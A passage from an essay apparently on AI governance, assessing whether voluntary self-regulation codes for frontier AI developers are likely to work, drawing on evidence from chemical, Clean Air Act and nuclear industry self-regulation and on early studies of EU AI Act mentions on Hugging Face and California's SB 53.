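A company's compliance record also matters. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) used data on American industrial facilities under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to study when companies keep their commitments to regulate themselves. Facilities with a history of poor compliance were significantly less likely to do so, which means self-regulation worked worst where it was most needed. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace enforcement that deters violations. A law does not guarantee such enforcement. New York City, for example, has only weakly enforced its audit rule for hiring tools.

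### Early evidence on AI law

In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) searched Hugging Face for signs of the EU's AI Act. They covered about 4.2 million repository cards, the pages that describe the models, datasets and demonstration apps people share there. They collected the data in September 2026, soon after the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models.

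Only 1,394 cards mentioned the Act, or about one in 3,000. Around 81% of those mentions were statements about compliance or responsibility, often only a sentence or two long, and they usually concerned who was responsible for complying rather than how anyone had complied. One owner claimed that a model fell outside the rules for general-purpose models because its training used less computing power than a set threshold. The owner attributed that threshold to the Act, but it came from non-binding guidance.

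The platform's users did little to police one another. The researchers found 15 discussions that alleged violations, and one user had started ten of them. In three of those ten, others reported that user for spam.

The one-in-3,000 figure is not a compliance rate, because many of the repositories probably have no duty that would require a mention, and a developer can comply without naming the Act, for example by publishing a summary of its training data. Data from a single point in time also cannot show whether the Act changed anything, but the figure will be a useful baseline if researchers repeat the search.

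California's SB 53 offers a better chance to measure the effect of a law. Researchers could compare what large developers' reports said before and after January 2026 about catastrophic risk, which the law covers, and about bias, which it does not. If the same companies began to disclose much more about catastrophic risk but not about bias, the law would be a plausible cause.

Other explanations are possible. Most of these companies had signed the EU code a few months earlier, and that code also concentrates on severe risks. Their models had also become more capable, so there was more danger to report. Meta could serve as a partial comparison because it refused to sign the EU code, but a single company provides only weak evidence.

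A study like this would also measure only what companies disclose. Those disclosures can leave it unclear whether companies keep their promises, as in the dispute over OpenAI's missing risk tiers.

### How far the results apply to AI developers

Responsible Care closely resembles the G7 code and the Seoul commitments, under which companies also choose their own targets and report on themselves. King and Lenox warn that such a code can work as a "smoke screen", because it makes good and bad performers look alike to outsiders. Responsible Care is a weaker guide to the EU code, since the AI Office can demand evidence and impose fines.

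Frontier AI also has far fewer companies than the chemical industry, which could help a code work. In a small group, one company may gain so much from the industry's good name that it will work to protect it even if others don't. The public can also tell OpenAI from Anthropic more easily than it could tell chemical companies apart, so more of the reputational damage from bad behavior falls on the developer responsible.

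The American nuclear industry shows that a small group can improve safety by regulating itself. King and Lenox cite research that credits the industry's own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had few members, regulation limited competition between them, and a government regulator was prepared to intervene. The institute twice gave its findings on a plant to the regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

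AI developers are few, but they compete intensely, and several have made their safety promises depend on what competitors do, whereas nobody would expect a nuclear operator to relax its safeguards because a plant in another state had done so. The US also has no federal regulator with power over AI models comparable to the nuclear regulator's power over plants. Andrew King lists outside pressure and impartial evaluation among the features of effective programmes in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. In Europe, the AI Office could supply both if it has enough staff.

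The early results on accidents suggest that AI codes may reduce some risks more than others. A developer loses its own property when someone steals its model, so it has a reason to follow a code on security even if nobody checks. But when Larkfield's hiring model turns away older applicants, the applicants suffer most of the harm. A voluntary promise about bias therefore probably needs outside checks more than a promise to guard model weights does.

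It will be hard to test any of this with the methods researchers used on chemical plants. Those researchers had thousands of plants to compare, while only a dozen or so companies train frontier models. They also had annual emissions figures for named companies, inside and outside the programme. California, New York and Illinois will publish only anonymised totals of AI incidents, so researchers can't use them to check whether developers that promised more had fewer incidents.
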